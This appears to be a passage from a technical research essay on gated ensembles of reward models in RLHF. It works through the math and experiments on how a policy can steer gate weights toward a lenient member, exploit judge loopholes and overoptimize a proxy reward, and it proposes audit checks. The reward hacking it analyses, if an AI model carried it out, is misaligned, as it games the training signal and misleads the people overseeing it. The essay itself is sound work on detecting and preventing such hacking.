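Suppose an edit changes the logits by small amounts dgᵢ. The logarithm of wᵢ is gᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The second part changes by the weighted average of the dgⱼ, a standard property of softmax that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, places in a more general setting. So

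dwᵢ = wᵢ · (dgᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ · dgⱼ)

Multiplying by the scores and adding up gives the local steering term:

Σᵢ rᵢ · dwᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ · dgᵢ − (Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ) · (Σⱼ wⱼ · dgⱼ)

The right side is the covariance between the members' scores and the changes in their logits, with each member counted according to its weight. An edit earns reward through the gate if it raises the logits of members that score the response above the weighted average, but not if it raises every logit by the same amount.

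For larger changes, the steering term is exactly the weighted covariance between the new scores r′ᵢ and the ratios w′ᵢ/wᵢ, if every old weight is positive. *The Price Equation Program* gives the same formula for natural selection, with fitness in place of the ratios. From A to B, the strict member's ratio is 0.125 and the lenient member's is 4.5. The weighted covariance between these ratios and B's scores is again 0.49.

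With two members, the local formula becomes

w_strict · w_lenient · (r_lenient − r_strict) · (dg_lenient − dg_strict)

With A's weights and B's scores, moving the logits one unit further apart raises the reward by about 0.16 · 0.7 = 0.11. This rate is highest at equal weights, where it is 0.175. If the strict member has 99% of the weight, the rate is only 0.007, so small edits barely raise the reward.

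A gate that puts nearly all its weight on one member can still be vulnerable to large changes in the response. Standard policy-gradient training compares the scores of complete responses and doesn't use the gate's gradient. If the gate already gives the lenient member most of the weight on one sampled response, the policy can learn from that response directly. A hard router is an extreme case, since its weights are constant almost everywhere and jump at the boundaries between members.

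### The most that steering can earn

A weighted average can't exceed its highest score, so the best a policy can do with a given response is to put all the weight on the member that scores it highest. If G is the lenient member's logit minus the strict member's, B earns

0.9 − 0.7 / (1 + e^G)

This is 0.55 at G = 0, 0.83 at G = 2.2 and 0.89 at G = 4, and it approaches 0.9 as G grows. B's steering term relative to A can therefore be at most 0.9 − 0.34 = 0.56, and it is 0.49 in the example.

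If a policy could steer the gate without affecting the members' scores, it would in effect be training against the highest score that any member gives, the opposite of the worst-case score. Suppose one of five members overrates a response by 1 point and the others score it correctly. The uniform mean would overrate the response by 0.2 points, while a freely steered gate would overrate it by nearly 1 point. Real policies have less freedom, because wording that shifts the gate's weights may also change the scores.

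Members with different offsets can make steering pay even when none of them has learned a wrong preference. The arbitrary per-prompt offsets that Eisenstein and colleagues warned about therefore matter for response-dependent weights too. If the lenient member adds a constant C to every response to a prompt, the gate's preference for B over A changes from 0.21 to

0.21 + 0.7 · C

B leads by 0.91 when C = 1, but A leads by 0.14 when C = −0.5. The individual reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is the same for both values of C, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Under the uniform mean, C shifts both responses' scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Models trained to predict absolute ratings don't have this arbitrary offset, although their scales may still differ.

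### A gate can prefer a response that every member scores lower

Suppose a rewrite of A gets 0.5 from the strict member and 0.68 from the lenient member, both lower than A's scores. If the rewrite moves the weights from 0.8/0.2 to 0.1/0.9, its gated score is 0.662, which beats A's 0.62. This can't happen with the uniform mean or the worst-case score, because both always fall when every member's score falls. If an auditor finds such a pair, the change in weights must have caused the gain.

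The closest existing theory comes from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an agent that learns what its reward function is while also trying to maximize it. Its final reward is

Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

where h is the history of its actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability that R is the right reward function given that history. This has the same form as a gated reward, with candidate reward functions as members and their probabilities as weights. A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's choice of actions can change the expected reward function.

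In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child chooses between becoming a banker, worth 10, and becoming a doctor, worth 1. The child's reward function depends on which parent it asks. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father is therefore better under either reward function, but the child asks the mother because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce such a choice after some relabeling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

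They also trained simple agents on a version of this example in a grid of 12 squares. Going straight to the money earned 9.9 under the banker reward function. The agent with a riggable process instead learned to visit the mother first, although her answer was always the same, and earned 9.5. In another version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided asking either, because that kept its reward half banker and half doctor. It went straight to the money and expected 4.9, but earned −0.1 under the doctor reward function. These agents learned to influence their own weights, but they were choosing among a few moves in a tiny world, not writing text for learned reward models.

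Another of their examples shows how auditors who track average weights could miss steering. An agent plays chess as white or black depending on a coin flip, and is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward function still applies half the time, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier. Similarly, a policy could shift weight toward the lenient member on some prompts and away from it on others, leaving the average weights unchanged even if every shift earned reward. The steering term would show this because it pairs each change in weight with the scores for that response.

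### From a reward gap to a trained policy

How far a gap of 0.21 moves the policy depends on β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman gives a short proof. For any policy π, the average reward after the penalty equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the same formula to a worst-case reward.

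Suppose the starting model writes A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and β is 0.05. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A removes Z and gives the odds of B:

(0.01 / 0.99) · e^((R_B − R_A)/β)

Under the gate, the exponent is 0.21/0.05 = 4.2, which multiplies the odds by about 67 and raises B to 40%. Under the uniform mean, the exponent is −0.10/0.05 = −2, and B falls to 0.14%. Under the worst-case score, B falls to about 0.0003%.

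With the gate, the average proxy reward rises from 0.62 to 0.70. True quality, which matches the strict member's scores here, falls from 0.60 to 0.44. The steering term causes this overoptimization, since B would score lower than A if the weights stayed the same.

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the preference for B. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes B 7.6% of the time, still more often than the starting model does. At β = 0.02, it writes B 99.7% of the time. Under the uniform mean, the optimal policy writes B less often than the starting model does at every positive β.

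### When the gate does better than the mean

The comparison can also go the other way. The strict member correctly gives response C 0.4, and the lenient member gives it 1.2. The gate keeps the weights at 0.8/0.2, so C's gated score is 0.56, below A's 0.62. The uniform mean ranks C higher, at 0.8 to A's 0.65. The worst-case score ranks A higher, at 0.6 to C's 0.4.

C's steering term relative to A is zero. The lenient member's error is larger than it was on B, but the gate gives that member little weight. A variance penalty would not necessarily help. With λ = 0.5, the value that gave Coste and colleagues their best results in best-of-n sampling, C would score 0.72 and A 0.65, so C would still win. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

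*Multi-Reward Hacking* provides experimental evidence that a gate can outperform a sum when correctness is the anchor and brevity is the auxiliary reward. Because that gate adds a bonus, its weights don't add up to one. The paper's simple model compares a careful style with a careless one. In one setting, the careful style is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, while the careless style is always brief but correct only 10% of the time. In each style, 10% of responses are both correct and brief.

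The average of the two rewards is 0.505 for the careful style and 0.55 for the careless style, so averaging favors carelessness. The worst-case score rewards only responses that are both correct and brief, and it is 0.1 for both styles. If the gate adds a bonus of 0.5 for brevity when the answer is correct, the careful style earns 0.96 and the careless style 0.15. For an idealized version of GRPO, the paper proves that if the auxiliary reward is easier to obtain, any rule that treats both rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone leads the policy to the careless style. This happens even if the policy starts out strongly favoring the careful one.

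Experiments on language models support this. When a brevity reward was added to the correctness reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.220 on pass@4, which measures success within four attempts. With the gated reward, it scored 0.581, and its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. In one example from a smaller model, the policy trained on the sum answered a remainder problem in eight tokens and got it wrong, while the policy trained with the gate worked through the problem and got it right. The gate used a more reliable signal than most gates over reward models have, because software can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution.

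### When every member makes the same error

Response D has a true quality of 0.2, but the strict member scores it 0.8 and the lenient member scores it 0.9, each 0.2 higher than the same member's score for A. With the weights still at 0.8/0.2, D therefore leads A by 0.2 under the gate, the uniform mean and the worst-case score. No other weights would put A ahead, because any weighted average of D's scores is at least 0.8 and any weighted average of A's is at most 0.7.

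Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors like this in practice. They trained policies for a dialogue task against five reward models and against the average of all five. In the human preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. After training, lists appeared in roughly half of the responses from the policies trained against three of the single models and from those trained against the average. Starting the reward models from different pretraining runs did not prevent this shared error.

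The table shows how often the optimal policy would write B, C or D if each in turn were the only alternative to A. Each alternative starts at 1%, and β is 0.05.

| Alternative to A | Gated score | Uniform mean | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: lenient error, weight moves toward it | 40% | 0.14% | 0.0003% |
| C: lenient error, weight stays away from it | 0.3% | 17% | 0.02% |
| D: shared error | 36% | 36% | 36% |

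The worst-case score does best here partly because the strict member is right about A, B and C. How the gate compares with the uniform mean depends on whether responses like B or C are more common in training.

### The conditions for harmful steering

A large steering term doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. Let q′ be the true quality of the new response and e′ᵢ = r′ᵢ − q′ the error of each member. Because the changes in weight add up to zero, q′ drops out of the steering term:

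Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) · r′ᵢ = Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) · e′ᵢ

The steering term therefore measures the effect of moving weight between members with different errors. It is positive when weight moves from an accurate member to one that overrates the response, as with B, and also when weight moves from a member that underrates the response to an accurate one. Suppose a policy replaces a vague description of an algorithm with working code of quality 0.9. A general member gives the code 0.4 and a coding member gives it 0.9. If the coding member's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the steering term is 0.35. This shift is harmless because the weight moves to the member that scores the code accurately, which brings the combined score to 0.85, close to the true quality.

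Harmful steering needs three things:

- A member overrates some class of responses.
- The gate gives that member more weight on those responses than its accuracy justifies, and the extra weight outweighs any loss in the score term.
- The policy writes such responses often enough for training to reinforce them.

In the example, B earns 0.2 + 0.7 · w, where w is the lenient member's weight. B beats A only if w exceeds 0.6. A gate that raised the lenient member's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 would be wrong, but the policy would gain nothing by writing B instead of A.

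The best evidence on how often a policy must write such responses comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. In each run, a single language-model judge decided whether the answer was correct, so there was no gate. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded uses per step.

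The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six runs, and the one that the policy wrote most often came first in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because the original model almost never produced them. Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from that model contained any of the 14 patterns.

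The same calculation can give a rough estimate for a gate. Suppose 1% of responses have a certain style, the lenient member overrates half of these, and the gate gives it too much weight on a fifth of those. Then 256 responses contain about 1.3 that the lenient member overrates, but only about 0.26 successful cases of steering, because steering needs both mistakes at once. This protection is weaker if the same feature causes both, as when a storytelling style raises both the lenient member's score and the weight the gate gives it. Both mistakes may also become more common on text unlike the training data. The threshold of 1.92 comes from one training setup with no KL penalty, so it shouldn't be used as a general safety limit.

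A rare form of steering may also appear late in training. In several runs, Lyu and colleagues saw the policy switch from the first loophole to another that the judge accepted more often. In three of the runs with only two added patterns, the switch began 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploitation. Before training, the later patterns had exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, which made them look unlikely to take hold. Once most responses used the first loophole, another pattern could become more common only if it earned more reward than that loophole. A policy might likewise start by exploiting an error that needs no change in weights, then switch to a form of steering that earns more reward.

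Difficult prompts make exploitation more likely. Lyu and colleagues saw it only on problems the starting model rarely solved. On those problems, GRPO's standardization within each group reinforced an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. An auditor looking for steering should therefore include prompts the policy can't yet answer well, like the question about the railway station.

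## Check how the weights behave on unfamiliar outputs

A gate learns to assign weights from a fixed set of prompts and responses, but training moves the policy toward responses outside that set. The weights still add up to one for those responses, even if no member scores them accurately. The gate's formula may then affect which member dominates more than the members' accuracy does.

### Softmax gates can settle on one member

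Consider a softmax gate over two members whose logits are linear functions of the response's features. Suppose the logits are equal on a typical training response, and the gap between them grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance in some direction. At distance d, the larger weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5·d))

The weight on the favored member is 0.73 at distance 2 and 0.993 at distance 10. By distance 10, the gate puts nearly all the weight on that member, so the ensemble is in effect a single reward model. If that member overrates a response by 1 point and the other scores it correctly, the gated score is 0.73 points too high at distance 2 and 0.99 at distance 10. The uniform mean is 0.5 points too high at any distance.

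The slope of 0.5 may fit the training data well, but those data don't show whether it still holds at distance 10. If the dominant member is lenient there, the policy can exploit it without further steering.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a general version of this for classifiers. A softmax gate has the same form as a classifier, with ensemble members in place of classes. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, within which its logits are linear. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow steadily. For almost every starting input, the softmax weight on one class then approaches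 1, unless two classes have identical slopes in that region. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent this. In the example above, a temperature of 2 only moves the weight of 0.993 from distance 10 to distance 20.

This limit doesn't carry over directly to a gate that reads a transformer's hidden state. As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound. Most transformers rescale their final hidden state with a normalization layer, which gives a state of n numbers a length of about √n, apart from learned scaling factors. If a is the difference between the two members' coefficient vectors in a linear gate, the gap between their logits is then at most

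‖a‖ · √n

plus any constant offset. With n = 4,096 and no offset, a length of 0.02 for a limits the gap to 1.28 and the larger weight to 0.78. A length of 0.1 allows a gap of 6.4 and a weight of 0.998. Normalization therefore rules out the infinite limit but not saturation. An auditor can calculate this bound for a linear gate. For a gate with hidden layers, such as ArmoRM's, it is easier to measure the weights on unusual text.

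There is some theoretical support for expecting gates with hidden layers to produce bounded logits too. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. They prove that a single normalization layer anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output bounded on every input. Without such a layer, training on some datasets produces a network whose output grows without limit. In small experiments on one-dimensional data, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of networks with normalization soon leveled off.

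The guarantee depends on the training process, because some networks with normalization fit the data equally well but have arbitrarily large outputs. A bounded output can still be wrong. For example, a gate whose logit gap levels off at 5 keeps 99.3% of the weight on one member, however strange the response becomes.

### Distance-based weights can favor the wrong member

Another kind of gate gives each member a center, meaning a point in feature space where the member is supposed to be reliable, and a width. The member's kernel falls off with distance from the center, and the gate divides each kernel by their sum:

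kᵢ(z) = e^(−‖z − cᵢ‖² / (2sᵢ²)), wᵢ(z) = kᵢ(z) / Σⱼ kⱼ(z)

Here z is the position of the input, cᵢ the center and sᵢ the width. The nearest member need not dominate. For example, a broad member might have center 0 and width 3, and a specialist center 4 and width 1. The last column of the table uses the same kernels as softmax logits instead of dividing them by their sum.

| Position | Broad member's kernel | Specialist's kernel | Weight on broad member | Weight on broad member, kernels as logits |
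|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.00000002 | 0.999996 | 0.501 |

The specialist has the larger weight only between positions 3 and 6. At position 10, the broad member has almost all the weight, although the specialist's center is nearer. Both kernels are close to zero there, which indicates that neither member has relevant training, but dividing by their sum removes that information. Far enough from the centers, the member with the largest width has the most weight in every direction. A policy that drifts past the specialist's region would therefore be scored mainly by the broad member again, on responses that member may never have been trained to judge.

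Using kernels as logits avoids the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that a softmax over weighted sums of such kernels approaches equal weights far from the training data, so a reward ensemble weighted this way falls back to the uniform mean. Unless training scales the kernels up, this also makes the weights more even on familiar inputs, as the first row shows.

Equal widths also remove the broad member's advantage, but the weights still saturate. The squared terms cancel, leaving a softmax with linear logits. If both members in the example had a width of 3, the specialist would get 97% of the weight at position 10, and its share would keep growing at higher positions.

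Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, use normalized kernels to route prompts among seven language-model adapters, which are small trainable additions to a base model. The adapter with the largest share predicted held-out text best on about 90% of prompts, compared with about 15% after they shuffled the shares among prompts. The held-out prompts came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data, so this result is little evidence of how the routing behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The features are percentiles within that collection of prompts, which keeps them bounded, but a prompt far outside the collection gets the same coordinate as one at its edge and so looks more familiar than it is.

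### Confident members can take over

A gate can also weight members by how certain they are. If member i reports a variance vᵢ for its score, inverse-variance weighting sets

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/vⱼ)

For reported variances of 0.04 and 1, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04. These weights minimize the variance of the combined error if the members' errors are independent and average zero, and if the reported variances are correct. Suppose the first member is overconfident and its true error variance is 4. The combined error then has a variance of

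0.96² · 4 + 0.04² · 1 ≈ 3.7

The uniform mean would have a variance of 1.25, and inverse-variance weights based on the true variances would give 0.8. Overconfidence has given the weighted score about three times the variance of the uniform mean. A consistent error does similar harm. If the confident member overrates a class of responses by 2 points, the combined score overrates it by 1.92.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a hard version of this rule. Its reward model has several output heads, each giving a mean and a standard deviation for every response. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the main reward, so the choice of head depends on the response. The method combines this reward with a worst-case term, which limits how much a single confident head can add. The paper presents evidence that the standard deviation reflects each head's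 confidence, but confidence on ordinary data doesn't guarantee accuracy on responses the policy finds by optimizing.

Research on Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives reason for caution about inverse-variance weights. Gaussian processes are a favorable case for these weights because their variance returns to a preset high value far from the data, whereas neural reward models have no built-in tendency to become less certain on unfamiliar text. Even so, *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) warns that a model's reported precision isn't necessarily the right measure of its reliability, and *Precision Aggregated Local Models* (2020) found that weights based only on precision could fail to identify which local model to trust. Weights can instead depend on how far the data have reduced each model's variance or entropy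 from its starting value. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) compares these two options and concludes that neither is better in every case.

Their variance estimates can also be noisy. A variance estimated from K scores has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five scores (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*). Suppose two members both have a true variance of 1, and each estimates it from five heads. If one estimate is 71% too low and the other is 71% too high, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14, although the members are equally reliable.

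### What tests on unfamiliar data show

Several groups have measured how well routers perform on new data. Most of these routers choose a language model to answer a prompt, not a reward model to score a response. These results are indirect evidence about reward gates, because the new data came from other benchmarks, not from a policy in training.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a router that finds the 100 most similar training prompts and picks the model that did best on them. The researchers held out one family of tasks at a time. On average, a single training family then supplied 78.4% of a new prompt's neighbors, but it was rarely the family whose results best predicted which model to use. The router scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines answer quality and cost, about the same as always choosing the model that was best on the training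 data (0.6618). Replacing the text embeddings with a language model's hidden states raised the router's score to 0.7007.

Smaller shifts do less damage. In *LLM Router*, a 2026 study of routing from a model's internal activations, routers trained on science and engineering questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower on humanities and social science questions than routers trained on a broad mix. BayesianRouter, which unlike *LLM Router* chooses among reward models, lost nearly all of its lead over the best single member on RewardBench 2. Wu and Lu found that an encoder almost four times as large raised BayesianRouter's accuracy on that benchmark by only 0.14 points.

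High accuracy on familiar data can also mean very little. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router whose accuracy fell from 78.7% on familiar queries to 39.2% on medical questions. It had learned to send almost every query to one small model, which was the right choice for 79.3% of the familiar queries. When it did distinguish between queries, it relied mostly on their length. A policy could easily influence a reward gate that relied on response length.

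Routers also do worst on hard inputs, where their choice matters most. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 12 routers picked a wrong model 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard queries as on easy ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because fewer models can answer a hard query. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of that difficulty by comparing choices on the same token. It studied language models whose internal router sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks. For each token in a correct solution, it compared the router's choice with 32 alternatives that used the same amount of computation. The router's choice was the best of the 33 on 51.9% of the tokens that the model predicted confidently, but on only 0.8% of the hardest tokens. A random choice would be the best about 3% of the time.

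Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which measures the loss only for the sub-networks the router selected. LASeR and the second stage of BayesianRouter have a similar limitation, because they receive feedback only for the reward model they chose. ArmoRM's gate does not have this limitation, since all 19 scores enter its training loss.

Uncertainty estimates have had fewer tests under these conditions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. On RewardBench, their predicted preference probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, but no method was best throughout. The study attributes weaker gains from larger models to greater overconfidence. It did not test the estimates during reinforcement learning. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that reward models that estimate whether a partial solution will succeed were too optimistic,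 and more so when a weaker model wrote the solution or the problems were harder. Calibration therefore depends on which model writes the responses, and the policy writing them keeps changing during training.

Some methods come with a formal guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adjusts its reward intervals until they cover a chosen share of a calibration set. The guarantee assumes that new responses are exchangeable with the calibration samples, which roughly means that both come from the same source. This assumption fails once the policy has moved away from the model that wrote those samples.

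### Checks to run before training

Before the main run, an auditor can test the gate on responses from a partly trained policy. These can come from several checkpoints saved during a short run against the uniform mean. That run doesn't train the policy to exploit the gate's mistakes, so the auditor should also sample many responses per prompt from each checkpoint and keep those with the highest gated scores.

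The cheapest check is the entropy of the weights:

H = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log wᵢ

Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of members. In the first example, it falls from 1.79 at distance 2 to 1.04 at distance 10. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, measure usage both for each input and across the whole dataset. Auditing a reward gate requires both measures, because a gate that sends half of the responses to each of two members has an effective number of 1 on every response but 2 across the dataset, while a gate that has collapsed onto one member has 1 on both. The auditor should compare both numbers on the starting model's responses with those on each checkpoint's responses, and investigate if either drops sharply.

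Entropy shows whether one member dominates, not whether it deserves to. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform for comparing routers, likewise cautions that more varied choices aren't better unless they lead to better responses. The next check is therefore the gate's accuracy:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompts from each checkpoint, and score them with every member.
2. Ask trusted judges to label pairs on which the members disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch shared errors.
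3. Measure how often the gated score ranks the better response first, separately for each checkpoint.
4. Compare this with the uniform mean, the best single member, and the same gate with its weights shuffled among prompts.

Labeling mostly disagreements saves money. If members disagree on 15% of pairs, finding 400 disagreements takes about 2,700 pairs, but only those 400 and the random sample need labels. With 400 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. When the weights are shuffled across prompts, the weights for both responses in a pair should move to the same new prompt. If shuffling barely lowers the accuracy, matching the weights to the input adds little.

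A gate with inverse-variance weights also requires measuring each member's squared error divided by its reported variance, averaged over the responses. The error is the difference between the member's score and a trusted score on the same scale. The average should be close to 1. For the overconfident member described above, it would be 4/0.04 = 100. If the average starts near 1 and rises from checkpoint to checkpoint, the member is becoming overconfident on the responses the policy is learning to write.

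## What training experiments show about averaged, worst-case and gated rewards

Testing a gate on saved responses can reveal its mistakes, but only a training run can show whether a policy learns to exploit them. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a learned, response-dependent gate over several reward models while recording how the weights changed. Most of the evidence comes from ensembles that combine rewards by a fixed rule, and the rest comes from experiments that used a gated reward to study something else.

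### Five copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles in 2023. Following the protocol of Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, all the same size, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. The members learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately made 25% of the preference labels wrong, because human labelers disagree about that often.

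In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the uniform mean, the worst-case score and the variance-penalized score all beat the average single ensemble member. They raised final gold reward by about 30% with correct labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, selecting by the uniform mean led to overoptimization, while selecting by either of the other two scores did not.

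Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which left it with a much lower gold reward. With noisy labels, the uniform mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the worst-case and variance-penalized scores.

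In the worst-case runs, the weights also depend on the response, but a change in the weights can never raise the reward. These runs therefore show that, with this restriction and a small KL penalty, a policy can train against changing weights without overoptimizing. A learned gate has no such restriction, so a change in its weights can raise the reward.

During these PPO runs, Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the members' scores, which is more directly relevant to gates. Under the uniform mean, the variance nearly tripled with correct labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the variance-penalized score with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels.

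The gap between the highest and lowest member scores limits how much reward a policy can gain by steering the weights. If the variance of the scores triples, their standard deviation rises by a factor of about 1.7, and the gaps between members tend to grow about as much. The policy trained on the uniform mean had no input-dependent weights to steer, yet it moved toward responses where steering would have gained more reward. This happened even though its five reward models were near copies of one another, with no specialties for a gate to choose between.

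### Members with different pretraining

The five members of each of those ensembles started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the source.

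On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Models with the same pretraining as the model that picked a response also tended to overrate it, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower.

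During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the models had different pretraining. Accuracy on the original preference data would not have shown this, which is another reason to test a gate on responses from later policy checkpoints.

Averaging worked better when the ensemble members had different pretraining. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task with the 3-billion-parameter models, summaries chosen by the uniform mean of five such members beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five members with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single member. For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies to convergence with KL penalties of different strengths. Weaker penalties let the policies move further from the starting model,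 and the reward from the larger evaluation model sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most clearly with single members and in many cases with ensembles that shared pretraining. With different pretraining, it happened only when the members were the smallest models.

The two studies had conflicting results for the worst-case score. Coste and colleagues found that it matched or beat the alternatives, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The differences between rules were small in the second study, and the uniform mean was usually the best or close to it.

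The quality of the ensemble members may partly explain this. Coste and colleagues used small reward models, and cautious rules had the clearest advantage when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller models on the Reddit task. Using the lowest score helps most when single members make large, independent errors. As the members improve, it more often lowers the score of a good response needlessly.

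The amount of overoptimization measured also depended on the judge. The gold standard was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on that data, showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning. A gold model trained on the members' own data can share their errors, so its scores can understate overoptimization.

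Some errors persisted with every kind of ensemble. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length during training on the uniform mean of the members' rewards, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source also doubled. On the news task, where the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the members gave higher rewards for these changes, so shifting weight between members would not have prevented them.

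Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles need more diverse members. Diversity helps a uniform mean because diverse errors partly cancel. With a response-dependent gate, more disagreement among members gives the gate better options when it chooses well, but also increases the reward a policy can gain by making it choose badly. Neither study measured this trade-off, because neither tested a learned gate.

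### Later tests of cautious ensembles

Five separate reward models take a lot of memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tried a cheaper design in which three linear scoring heads share one network. The reward is the lowest of the three scores:

R(x, y) = minᵢ hᵢ(f(x, y))

where f is the shared network and hᵢ is one of the heads. This resembles ArmoRM's layout, with the minimum in place of a learned gate.

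Ahmed and colleagues ran PPO for 15 passes over the data, with three random seeds per method. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model avoided much of that decline and finished with a gold reward similar to that of three full reward models. It needed only one pass of reward model training, while each full model got three.

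The result suggests that a cautious rule can get some benefit from small differences between heads. It doesn't show that shared networks are diverse enough in general, because the three full models also came from one pretrained model, so the experiment compared an ensemble with little diversity to one with even less. Heads on a shared network raise a different problem for a gate, because an error in the shared features affects every head and no choice of weights removes it.

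Barla and colleagues applied worst-case rewards to DPO, without a separate reward model. They split the preference data into parts and trained one policy on each. Each policy's implicit reward for a response is the log-ratio of its probability for that response to the reference model's. To generate a response, the system combines the policies by favoring text to which they all assign high probability.

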